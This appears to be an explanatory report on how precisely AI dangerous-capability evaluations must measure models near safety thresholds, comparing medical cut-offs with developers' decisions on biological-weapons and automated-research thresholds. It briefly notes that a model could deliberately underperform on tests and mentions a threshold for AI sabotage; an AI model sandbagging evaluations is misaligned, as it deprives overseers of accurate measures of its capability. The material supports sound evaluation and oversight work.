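| Wang and colleagues | which group of questions to sample next, and when to stop | 20–40% of questions on three benchmarks |
| Kher and colleagues | which prompt to repeat next | 43–44% of answers on two tests of AI agents, over 50% on a dialogue test |
| Pilditch | when a question, or a whole test, needs no more attempts | 57–97% of attempts in nine settings |

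Pilditch's rule, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, stops an evaluation when a 97% Bayesian interval for the score is less than 5 points wide. In the nine settings, each with about 200 questions and ten planned attempts per question, scores from the shortened runs differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 points on average and at most 2.2 points. These differences reflect only the effect of stopping early and exclude the error from the choice of questions, which was the same in both versions.

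The rule also requires the same 5-point interval however close a score is to the threshold. A model that scores 61% needs no more precision than one that scores 90%, although a change of 2.2 points could reverse the decision for the first model but not the second. The rule is stricter only for scores below 1%, where it counts the interval as five times its actual width. This is a sensible precaution when even a rare success would be alarming, but none of the nine settings had a score that low. For a decision about safeguards, a developer could adapt the rule to stop testing once the interval lies entirely on one side of the threshold.

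Kher and colleagues concentrate on a threshold, but it applies to each prompt separately, such as a 95% success rate. The saving disappeared on a test of harmful requests because the model treated nearly every prompt the same way, so there were few unclear cases to concentrate on.

More elaborate ways of choosing questions do not always help. Hsu and Shekhar used older models' results to predict which questions would be most informative, but choosing at random sometimes worked better. Wrong predictions slow the method down, and so does a rule that almost never picks certain questions. Their intervals also apply only to a fixed set of questions, not to the wider population of tasks.

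A Bayesian rule with a 5% cutoff doesn't keep the miss rate at 5% for every true score. Kher and colleagues correctly note that their probabilities remain valid when earlier results determine which prompt comes next, but that validity depends on the prior. Suppose a developer treats all true scores as equally likely beforehand, checks four times, and clears a model as soon as the probability that it is over the threshold falls to 5%. A model exactly at the 60% threshold would then go without safeguards about 12% of the time. Before using such a rule, a developer should simulate it for true scores near the threshold and tighten it until misses are rare enough.

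### What if an error near the threshold costs little?

All of this assumes that a wrong classification is equally bad however far the model is from the threshold. But harm may rise smoothly with capability, in which case a sensible threshold is the point where the benefits of safeguards equal their drawbacks. Near that point the two are almost equal, so missing a model slightly above it does little damage, and a false alarm slightly below it wastes little.

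Suppose the damage from a miss is proportional to the model's distance past the threshold, d, and let k be the damage per point. With the trigger at the threshold,

expected damage = k × d × Φ( −d / standard error )

The further a model's true score is above the threshold, the more damaging a miss would be, but the less likely it is. The expected damage, which is the product of the two, is zero at the threshold, peaks about 0.75 standard errors above it, and then falls towards zero. At the peak, the chance of a miss is about 23% and the expected damage is 0.17 × k × standard error. With 200 tasks, the peak is at a true score of about 62.6%.

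The table compares this with a case in which every miss does the same damage, set here at 10 units. In the proportional case, k is 1 unit per point.

| True score | Chance of a miss, 200 tasks | Expected damage if proportional to distance | Expected damage if every miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0 | 5.0 |
| 61% | 39% | 0.39 | 3.9 |
| 62% | 28% | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| 63% | 19% | 0.57 | 1.9 |
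| 65% | 7% | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| 70% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If damage is proportional, only a finite number of tasks is worth paying for, even for the model with the highest expected damage. The standard error near 60% is about 49/√n points, which puts that model's expected damage at about 8.3k/√n. If k is $1 million per point and each task costs $4,000, adding tasks stops being worth the money at about 100 tasks. If k is $10 million, it stops at about 480, so a tenfold increase in k justifies fewer than five times as many tasks. Neither value of k justifies the 6,400 tasks needed to classify a model at 61% reliably.

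Troponin testing offers some evidence that errors near a cut-off can be this mild. In *Impact of high-sensitivity cardiac troponin I assay imprecision*, Li, Tew and colleagues (2024) added simulated error to the results of about 47,000 emergency patients. With a CV of 10%, the error wrongly moved 15.9% of patients at the cut-off of 5 ng/L into the low-risk group, compared with 0.1% of those at 6 ng/L. But very few of the misclassified patients were having a heart attack, and the error would have caused doctors to miss a heart attack in about 1 in 10,000 of all patients tested. Even with a CV of 50%, which misclassified 42% of patients at the cut-off, the figure was about 8 in 10,000.

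*Determination of Clinically Acceptable Analytical Variation of Cardiac Troponin at Decision Thresholds* (Pickering, Kavsak and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from a million simulated patients. At the low cut-off, adding up to 3 ng/L of variation changed the share of heart attacks detected by less than 0.3%. The added variation mainly reduced efficiency. With one of the two tests studied, the share of patients classified as low-risk fell from 53% to 44%, so more people would have needed further tests. At the upper reference limit, the higher cut-off used for diagnosis, variation of up to 25% also made little difference.

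These results weaken the case for a strict 10% limit at the cut-off. Aakre and colleagues add that if laboratories refused to report low values because they are imprecise, every patient would need repeated tests and emergency departments would become more crowded. They suggest this could increase the overall risk to patients, although no study has yet tested that.

The evidence applies to AI only where the threshold is similarly placed. The cut-off of 5 ng/L is far below the 99th percentile for the same test, which Apple and colleagues give as 16 ng/L for women and 34 ng/L for men, so patients just above 5 ng/L are mostly safe. A developer that sets an early-warning level well below the point of serious danger can likewise expect errors near it to do little harm, especially if the next evaluation could still catch the model. If the threshold marks the point where serious danger begins, the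 troponin studies give little reason to expect this.

### When harm jumps

The case for tightening is stronger if harm rises abruptly at the threshold. Missing a model at 61% is then as dangerous as missing one at 70%, and far more likely. Quadrupling the tasks to 800 reduces the expected damage from the 61% model by 1.1 of the table's units if every miss does 10 units of damage, but by only about 0.1 if damage is proportional to the model's distance above the threshold.

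Extra precision also remains valuable for longer when harm jumps at the threshold than when it grows in proportion to a model's distance above it. If true scores are evenly spread around the threshold, quadrupling the tasks halves the total expected damage when harm jumps. When harm is proportional, it removes three quarters of the damage, which then depends on the square of the standard error, and leaves little for further tasks to prevent. But even a jump in harm doesn't justify unlimited testing, because only a lower trigger can make misses rarer for a model exactly at the threshold.

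A smooth rise, like the one around the HbA1c cut-off for diabetes, seems the better assumption when a score measures general skill that helps many people do somewhat more harm, such as by writing more convincing fraudulent messages. It also suits a score that only decides whether a fuller evaluation follows. A jump is more plausible when crossing the threshold means the model has gained an ability that makes a dangerous project possible for the first time. A developer may also face a jump in its costs if a legal duty begins at an exact score, even though the danger to the public rises smoothly.

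In some cases, harm grows much faster than the score but without a sudden jump. For example, if an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, and the true score is the model's chance of completing each step, then a rise from 60% to 65% would more than double its chance of completing the attack, from 0.6% to 1.3%.

For most dangerous capabilities, nobody has measured how harm changes with a test score, so a developer has to state what it assumes about that relationship and plan the evaluation around it. If it cannot rule out a jump in harm, it can run enough tasks to detect the smallest score difference that matters and rely on a safety margin for models that score closer to the threshold than that.

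## What do AI developers do when a model is close to a threshold?

When a model is close to a threshold, developers mostly add safeguards early, gather several kinds of evidence and make a judgement. They rely little on running more tasks to make a single score more precise. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published long accounts of several such decisions.

Anthropic's voluntary framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, lists four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one concerns the automation of research. None of the definitions contains a benchmark score, a tolerable rate of misses or a maximum standard error. Anthropic says it cannot yet give much advance detail on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Only the definition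 for automated research includes a number that evaluators can readily compare with a measurement, and in November 2026 the measurement was almost exactly at that number.

### Twice the normal rate of progress

Anthropic considers the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI causes a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The second condition requires capabilities to improve at double the rate the company would otherwise expect, and double the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation is largely responsible. Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied the effective computing power behind a model by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81.

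METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

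Ratios are easier to handle as logarithms. If the logarithm of the measured ratio roughly follows a bell curve, its standard error is

( ln 2.8 − ln 1.5 ) / ( 2 × 1.96 ) = 0.16

or about 16%. The decision then depends on the rule for using the estimate, which Anthropic's definition leaves open:

| Rule | Acts when the estimate reaches | Verdict at 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Act if the estimate reaches the threshold | 2.0 | Not crossed |
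| Allow at most a 5% chance of a miss at the threshold | 1.5 | Treat as crossed |
| Act only with 95% confidence that the threshold is behind | 2.6 | Not crossed |

The usual safety margin would therefore have triggered the safeguards. Without one, the verdict is about as likely to be wrong as right. If all rates were equally likely beforehand, the true figure has a 37% to 56% chance of exceeding 2, depending on how one treats the asymmetric interval.

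More precision would be hard to get. To exclude 2 with 95% confidence, an estimate of 1.9 would need its standard error to fall to about 3%, which would take about 26 times as much independent data. The data are the scores of successive models, and no company can train 26 times as many models.

More data would not remove the disagreement about method either. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are. The choice of baseline could also matter, because METR compared the recent rate with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much.

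METR nevertheless concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

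#### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had already published its own conclusion in an August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was over 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

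Readers of the public version learned which side of the threshold the estimate was on, but not that it was very close. With an error of even a few percent, 1.97 can't be distinguished from 2.03. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which METR describes as an early warning.

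Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, notes that Anthropic itself wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Her reading fits the policy's wording, which covers both expected and observed acceleration and requires only that AI's role be plausible. But the published measurements cannot show that she is right, because they are compatible with a rate well below 2.

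The wording of the threshold has had a larger effect than any of these errors. In February 2026 the policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers could take this to mean doubling either the progress of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, as Anthropic (2026) acknowledged when it chose the first meaning in April. Cotra estimates, very roughly, that doubling overall progress now requires speeding up researchers about tenfold, because their labour is only one input to progress, alongside computing power, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. A company could therefore double its researchers' productivity long before it came close to doubling the progress of AI capabilities.

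### The threshold for new biological weapons

Anthropic defines its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, by what people could do with a model's help. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team can use it in place of the world-leading specialists whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing new weapons.

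The most recent decision concerns Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as one model in two forms. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work can apply for Mythos. Anthropic again concluded that the model was below CB-2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model to plan research projects. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, but no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

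Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the verdict but asks what higher number would have changed it. A feasibility score of 3 out of 10 sounds low, but without a trigger fixed in advance, nobody can tell whether a 5 would have changed the verdict, or how much error in the graders' ratings the decision could tolerate.

#### Scores near and far from their marks

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the model two months earlier, in September, shows in more detail how scores inform the decision. It compares test results with "benchmarks of notable capability", which are levels at which a result deserves attention but does not by itself trigger safeguards.

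| Evaluation | Mark | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task 2 | above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | experts' average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | all 10 pathogens by at least one method | 1 of 10 |
| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | 75th percentile of 57 people | above the mark |
| Predicting which virus shells assemble | a specialised protein model | above the mark |

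The score of 0.81 is one point above its mark, so a small error could have put it below. But the score did not affect which safeguards applied, because the task bears on CB-1, and Anthropic already treats its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities and applies the corresponding safeguards. The company says that once such safeguards are in place, it may spend less time on whether a model has really crossed the threshold. This is sensible, because greater precision does not help when no result would change the decision.

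An apparently technical change can easily move a score. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the virology questions, the score of Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and that of Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic does not regard these differences as meaningful, and they are not when the mark is 0.221, because all four scores are well above it. But if a score of 0.57 had triggered safeguards, the update would have changed whether each model triggered them.

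Two of the tests bear on CB-2, and one of them compares the model with people. Since 2018, Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, has given 57 skilled people a set of RNA sequences with measured scores. They had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Each model made eight attempts. The human mark has an error of its own. If the 57 were a random sample of such specialists, the share of all specialists below their 75th percentile would have a standard error of

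√( 0.75 × 0.25 / 57 ) = 5.7 percentage points

so the mark could lie anywhere from about the 64th to the 86th percentile of the wider group. On prediction, Mythos 5.1 also beat the 90th percentile of the participants, which makes this uncertainty less important. A larger limitation is that all eight attempts were at the same task, so they cannot show how well the model would do on a different design problem.

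The model may also have had too small a budget. It could use tools for two hours and process a million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. People had two to three hours. At the price Anthropic later set for Fable 5.2, even a million tokens of output cost only $40, much less than a specialist's time. In a second version of the test, models had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight reports from earlier attempts, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the larger budget and how much from the reports, but the first version did not show the model at its best.

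#### How many experts?

Anthropic calls these tests necessary but not sufficient, and it based the CB-2 decision mainly on the judgments of people who had tried to plan attacks or research with the model's help. They found that the model rarely produced new ideas, accepted poor plans until someone challenged them, sometimes misreported the scientific literature and misjudged how specific a laboratory protocol had to be. Catching such mistakes takes the expertise that a CB-2 model would have to replace.

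This argument is persuasive, and the verdict seems right on the published evidence, but it relied on a small number of people. Experts rated the model's help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Anthropic describes ratings from three chemistry experts. Two compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, a 3 on the scale, and the third gave it a 0.

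The average of 3, 3 and 0 is 2, and the standard deviation is 1.7, so the standard error is 1.7/√3, or 1.0. With only three ratings, a 95% interval for the average extends 4.3 points each way, which covers the whole scale. If this spread were typical, reducing the standard error to a quarter of a point would take about 48 experts.

However, Anthropic emphasizes that no expert has yet rated a model at the level of a world-leading expert, an argument that does not depend on the average. With only three raters, this is also weak evidence. If 30% of all qualified chemists would have given the model a 4, there would still be a 34% chance (0.7³) that three chemists picked at random would all rate it lower. The biology experts, whose median rating was 2, provide separate evidence, but about a different kind of weapon.

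A planning exercise had the same problem. Two teams that included plant-disease specialists and three teams of general microbiologists used the model to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The organisers concluded that the model had largely closed the gap in expertise, which, if true, points towards CB-2. But with only five teams, the exercise could hardly have shown a gap, because even if both specialist teams had beaten the other three, that ranking would occur by chance one time in ten.

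Anthropic acknowledged "some uncertainty" about the verdict, partly because most participants used a version of the model that no longer refused harmful requests and may have been somewhat weaker than the final one. It therefore kept the wider biology safeguards it had introduced with Mythos 5, which restrict access to research abilities that could be used for good or harm. Anthropic had called the CB-2 decision for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than earlier ones, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

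So the company declined to say that the model had crossed the threshold but acted partly as though it had. This is in effect a safety margin with no stated width. Offering the model in two forms makes a false alarm less harmful, because a legitimate biologist can apply for the less restricted one. Even so, in cybersecurity, where Anthropic also chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1, it expected its filters to keep blocking some harmless requests.

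An ambiguous score does not always lead to this kind of precaution. On a test of running campaigns to influence public opinion, a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusals scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. The company classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to reveal differences between strong models and measured the effect on simulated people. Both are good reasons to call the result inconclusive and to build a better test, but they are not evidence that the model is below the threshold.

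### How Anthropic came to rely on judgement

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a numerical margin. Its evaluations were supposed to leave a "6x scaling buffer", so that a model that passed would still be safe after considerably more training. A year later, Anthropic reported that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its methods. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It had also left out some basic elicitation techniques, but considered the risk of a substantial shortfall low.

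Anthropic's October 2024 policy required the company to show that a model was "sufficiently far away" from a threshold. This requirement describes a safety margin in words, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model is safe without further safeguards. In May 2025 the company could no longer make that case for its newest model, Claude Opus 4, so it activated stricter protections, called ASL-3, without having shown that the model was over the threshold.

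By February 2026 Anthropic had concluded that the approach was not working as planned. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity", in which models have clearly approached a threshold but nobody can establish whether they have passed it. Its models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to make a strong argument that it was high.

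This zone resembles the grey zone around a laboratory cut-off, where the remedy is to measure again. Anthropic tried this by supporting a long trial in which people did laboratory work. The results were still ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. A second measurement helps only if it is finished before the decision, so a developer that relies on slow trials needs to keep precautionary safeguards in place while they run.

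In the same month, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out the research threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

Version 3.0 of the policy extended this practice. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models' capabilities, the ways they could cause harm, the safeguards in place and the overall level of risk. The central question is now whether the remaining risk is acceptable, rather than whether a model has crossed a threshold. A borderline score therefore matters less when strong safeguards are already in place, but judging the risk also requires measuring how well those safeguards work.

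The thresholds have kept changing. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has separate sections on that change and on the updated research threshold. Better definitions are welcome, but revising a threshold while models are close to it can change whether a model is judged to have crossed it, even if the models' capabilities haven't changed. For comparison, a company could report whether its newest model meets the old definition.

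### Alerts at Google DeepMind, precaution at OpenAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. The company leaves a margin by setting the alert for its early-warning evaluations below these levels, so that a model should trigger the alert before the next round of testing could find that it has reached a critical level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the critical level, and responded to the alert by testing more often and speeding up work on protections.

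The 2024 framework also covers what happens if a model sets off an alert before the protections are ready. The company could then pause, or take other measures such as developing more precise early-warning evaluations. This provision comes closer to requiring more precision near a critical level than any of Anthropic's thresholds do. Developing more precise evaluations is reasonable if the company uses new tasks and decides beforehand when to stop testing.

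OpenAI has relied more openly on precaution. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards when a model reaches "High" capability. In biology, this means the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In July 2025 the company treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use software, as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

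Under this rule, an imprecise evaluation leads to more safeguards because it rules out less. That gives a developer who wants to avoid safeguards a reason to pay for a more precise one. The effect depends on how much confidence the rule requires, since ruling out a High model with 80% confidence takes far fewer tasks than with 99% confidence.

### The case for judgement, and against it

Developers have good reasons not to rely on one score. Anthropic's models have beaten the best human results on many of its automated tests of AI research, so those tests can no longer measure further progress, and the company did not run them for Mythos 5.1. Tests also leave out much of what limits a real project. Mythos 5.1 stayed below CB-2 because of weaknesses such as poor judgement about which ideas to pursue, which people noticed mainly when they worked with it for hours. If a company had committed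 in 2024 to a cut-off on one virology test, it would now be bound by a poor measure of the danger.

Anthropic also concedes the main drawback of requiring a strong argument rather than a fixed test, which is that developers may have very different ideas of what makes an argument good. It thinks outside bodies should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

Outside reviewers have disagreed with Anthropic. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the February 2026 report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Mowshowitz writes that such assessments remain "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. Reed and colleagues found gaps in how developers' 2025 reports stated their uncertainty, which makes such disagreements harder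 to resolve. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 gives intervals for some scores, including its index of overall capability (162, with a 95% interval of 158 to 169), but does not connect that interval to an error rate for the decision.

Developers have so far been able to handle much of this vagueness by adding safeguards as a precaution, because the safeguards were affordable. Anthropic reports that it could introduce ASL-3 unilaterally and at reasonable cost, but doubts it can do the same at higher levels. It cites a RAND study that found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". If the next safeguards mean delaying a model for a year, a false alarm will be very expensive, and developers will find it harder to act only because they could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. They will then need to know more precisely how often their procedure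 is wrong.

Developers can estimate how often a procedure will err even when it relies on expert judgement. They could decide before testing how many experts to consult and which ratings would count as crossing the threshold. Suppose a developer consulted ten chemists instead of three and added safeguards if any of them gave the model a 4. If 30% of all qualified chemists would give that rating, the procedure would miss the model about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰), compared with 34% for three chemists. Consulting more chemists would also raise more false alarms. If only 2% of chemists would give a 4, and the developer considered such a model to be below the threshold, ten chemists would still trigger the safeguards about 18% of the time. Requiring two ratings of 4 would reduce that to under 2%, but raise the chance of missing the first model to about 15%.

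## When does a more precise score fail to settle the decision?

Extra tasks, repeated runs and larger panels of experts reduce random error, but that may be only a small part of what is wrong with a score. A precise score can still measure the wrong thing, understate the model's ability, be compared with a badly placed cut-off, or describe a model that a newer one has already replaced. Doctors have encountered versions of all four problems.

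### A precise measure of the wrong thing

HbA1c measures how much sugar has attached to the haemoglobin in red blood cells. Sugar attaches throughout a cell's life of roughly four months, so the result depends on how long the cells live as well as on blood sugar. If the sugar builds up steadily, cells that live 10% longer raise HbA1c by about 10%. A patient who would otherwise measure 44 mmol/mol would then measure 48, the usual cut-off for diabetes, without any rise in blood sugar, even if the instrument were perfect.

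Developers want to know how much harm people could do with a model, and a test score measures this indirectly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the connection in a laboratory by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

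OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a post by a researcher who helped run the trial. Yet in the trial, only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

The trial does not show that the models were useless. So few people finished that the success rate with AI could plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. People with AI also got further on nearly every step the researchers monitored. The trial came closer to measuring harm than a benchmark does, but was much less precise.

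Novices gained more from AI when they worked only on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. But a model's own score poorly predicted how well people did with its help. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, while novices using them scored 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, the best model alone scored 21%, while novices using models scored 28%.

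Cybersecurity shows a similar gap between skill on separate tasks and success in a whole operation. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 157 participants for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AI access generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a full attack. On the easiest attack, it raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical training. The models refused requests from half of the participants with AI access, so the results reflect the models' safeguards as well as their abilities.

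The gap between benchmarks and laboratory work may also have narrowed since 2025. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) examines the notebooks and chat records from the laboratory trial. In one task, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials had seemed to choose the right DNA, which suggested that most later failures came from a lack of manual skill. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, of whom 12 (41%) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

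The best response is to check the proxy against real outcomes, as medicine did with HbA1c. Long trials showed that lowering HbA1c prevents some complications of diabetes, and doctors measure glucose directly when a patient's abnormal red cells make HbA1c unreliable. For AI, METR proposes trials about twice a year to validate the benchmarks that developers run on every model. Nobody can yet draw a curve that converts a benchmark score into a likelihood of harm. Participants in each published trial had access to a mix of models, so each trial provides roughly one point on such a curve, and the trials used different tasks.

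### A score that understates ability

Doctors test lung function by having a patient blow into a spirometer, which measures the volume of air. A patient who blows half-heartedly gets a low result, and a more precise instrument would only measure the weak breath more exactly. Technicians therefore coach patients to keep blowing until almost no more air comes out. They also repeat the test and report the best acceptable result instead of the average.

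An AI evaluation can likewise stop too early. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. Scores were higher than at the limits evaluators typically use, but the size of the increase varied widely.

Results also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, keeps track of its work and turns its answers into actions. Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tried three scaffolds with each of five models on GAIA, a test of everyday research tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a programming benchmark with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that the same model's scores on a related benchmark's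 public leaderboard had a median spread of 15.6 points across scaffolds.

The table compares these shifts with the 3.5-point standard error of the hypothetical 200-task evaluation.

| What changed | Test | Shift (points) | Shift ÷ 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit raised from 64,000 to 5 million tokens | Humanity's Last Exam | 11.9 | 3.4 |
| Limit raised from 1 to 10 million tokens | FrontierMath | 11.7 | 3.3 |
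| Limit raised from 7.3 to 10 million tokens | TerminalBench | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Limit raised from 16 to 30 million tokens | SWE-Bench Pro | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| Scaffold, median across models | SWE-bench leaderboard | 15.6 | 4.5 |
| Scaffold, Claude Opus 4.7 | GAIA, level 2 | up to 28 | 8 |

Some of the large figures are probably too high. McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 FrontierMath problems, counted a problem as solved if any of a model's submissions was right, and in half the attempts told the model whether each submission was correct. The 28-point figure in Starace's study excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault. It drops to 14 if those attempts count as failures, and the scaffolds also had somewhat different tools. Different teams submitted the leaderboard results, and even repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold typically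 differed by 5.4 points. Still, each of the five large shifts would exceed the standard error even if halved.

Token limits can also make tests of dangerous abilities understate what a model can do. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The institute warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could carry it over a threshold. AISI still keeps the limit at 2.5 million tokens on one set of cybersecurity tasks so that results stay comparable over time, though it acknowledges that this understates models' abilities. A fixed limit is therefore suitable for tracking progress but not for deciding whether a model is safe without further protection.

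Raising a model's token limit does not always improve its score. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the cybersecurity tasks it failed, but doubling its limit to 5 million made almost no difference. Running out of tokens is therefore weak evidence that the limit caused the failure, although doubling the limit is a much smaller change than the 25-fold increase in the institute's warning.

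Evaluators can keep raising the token budget until the score stops rising, as spirometry technicians continue testing until the result stops rising. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a score is only a lower bound while it still rises with budget. Checking whether it does can be cheap. The institute's cybersecurity attempts cost about $10 each on average with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, one long attempt at each of the 200 hypothetical tasks would cost $2,000, half the assumed cost of writing one new task.

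Scaffolds are harder to account for because nobody knows what the best one would achieve. A developer can try several and use a separate set of tasks to choose the best, since the highest of several scores is partly luck. Past experience may not show how much to allow for better scaffolds that the developer didn't try. AISI found that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones do, and Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold proved wrong. A model could also underperform deliberately, and adding tasks would not correct for that.

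### A cut-off that is itself uncertain

The American Diabetes Association defines prediabetes as an HbA1c of at least 5.7%, while an international expert committee preferred 6.0% as the start of the high-risk range. A patient at 5.8% is therefore above one cut-off and below the other, and measuring HbA1c more precisely cannot show which cut-off is right.

AI cut-offs are less certain still. Most capability thresholds are described in words, so someone has to judge which test score corresponds to, say, significant help with a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues describe a more principled approach, in which a company or regulator decides how much risk is acceptable, models how a capability could lead to harm, and then finds the capability level at which the risk would become too high. US aviation regulators can start from a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.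 But for AI, risk estimates are highly unreliable, and the acceptable level depends on value judgements about benefits, the cost of safeguards and how cautious to be under uncertainty.

Suppose the hypothetical developer's best estimate of the right cut-off is 60%, but this estimate has a standard deviation of 5 points. If that uncertainty is independent of the random error in the score, the two combine as

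√(3.5² + 5²) = 6.1 points

The table shows how much adding tasks helps. The last column gives the trigger that keeps the chance of a miss at 5% for a model exactly at the right cut-off, wherever that cut-off is.

| Tasks | Standard error (points) | Combined with the uncertain cut-off | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 | 6.1 | 50.0% |
| 800 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 51.3% |
| 3,200 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 51.7% |
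| Unlimited | 0 | 5.0 | 51.8% |

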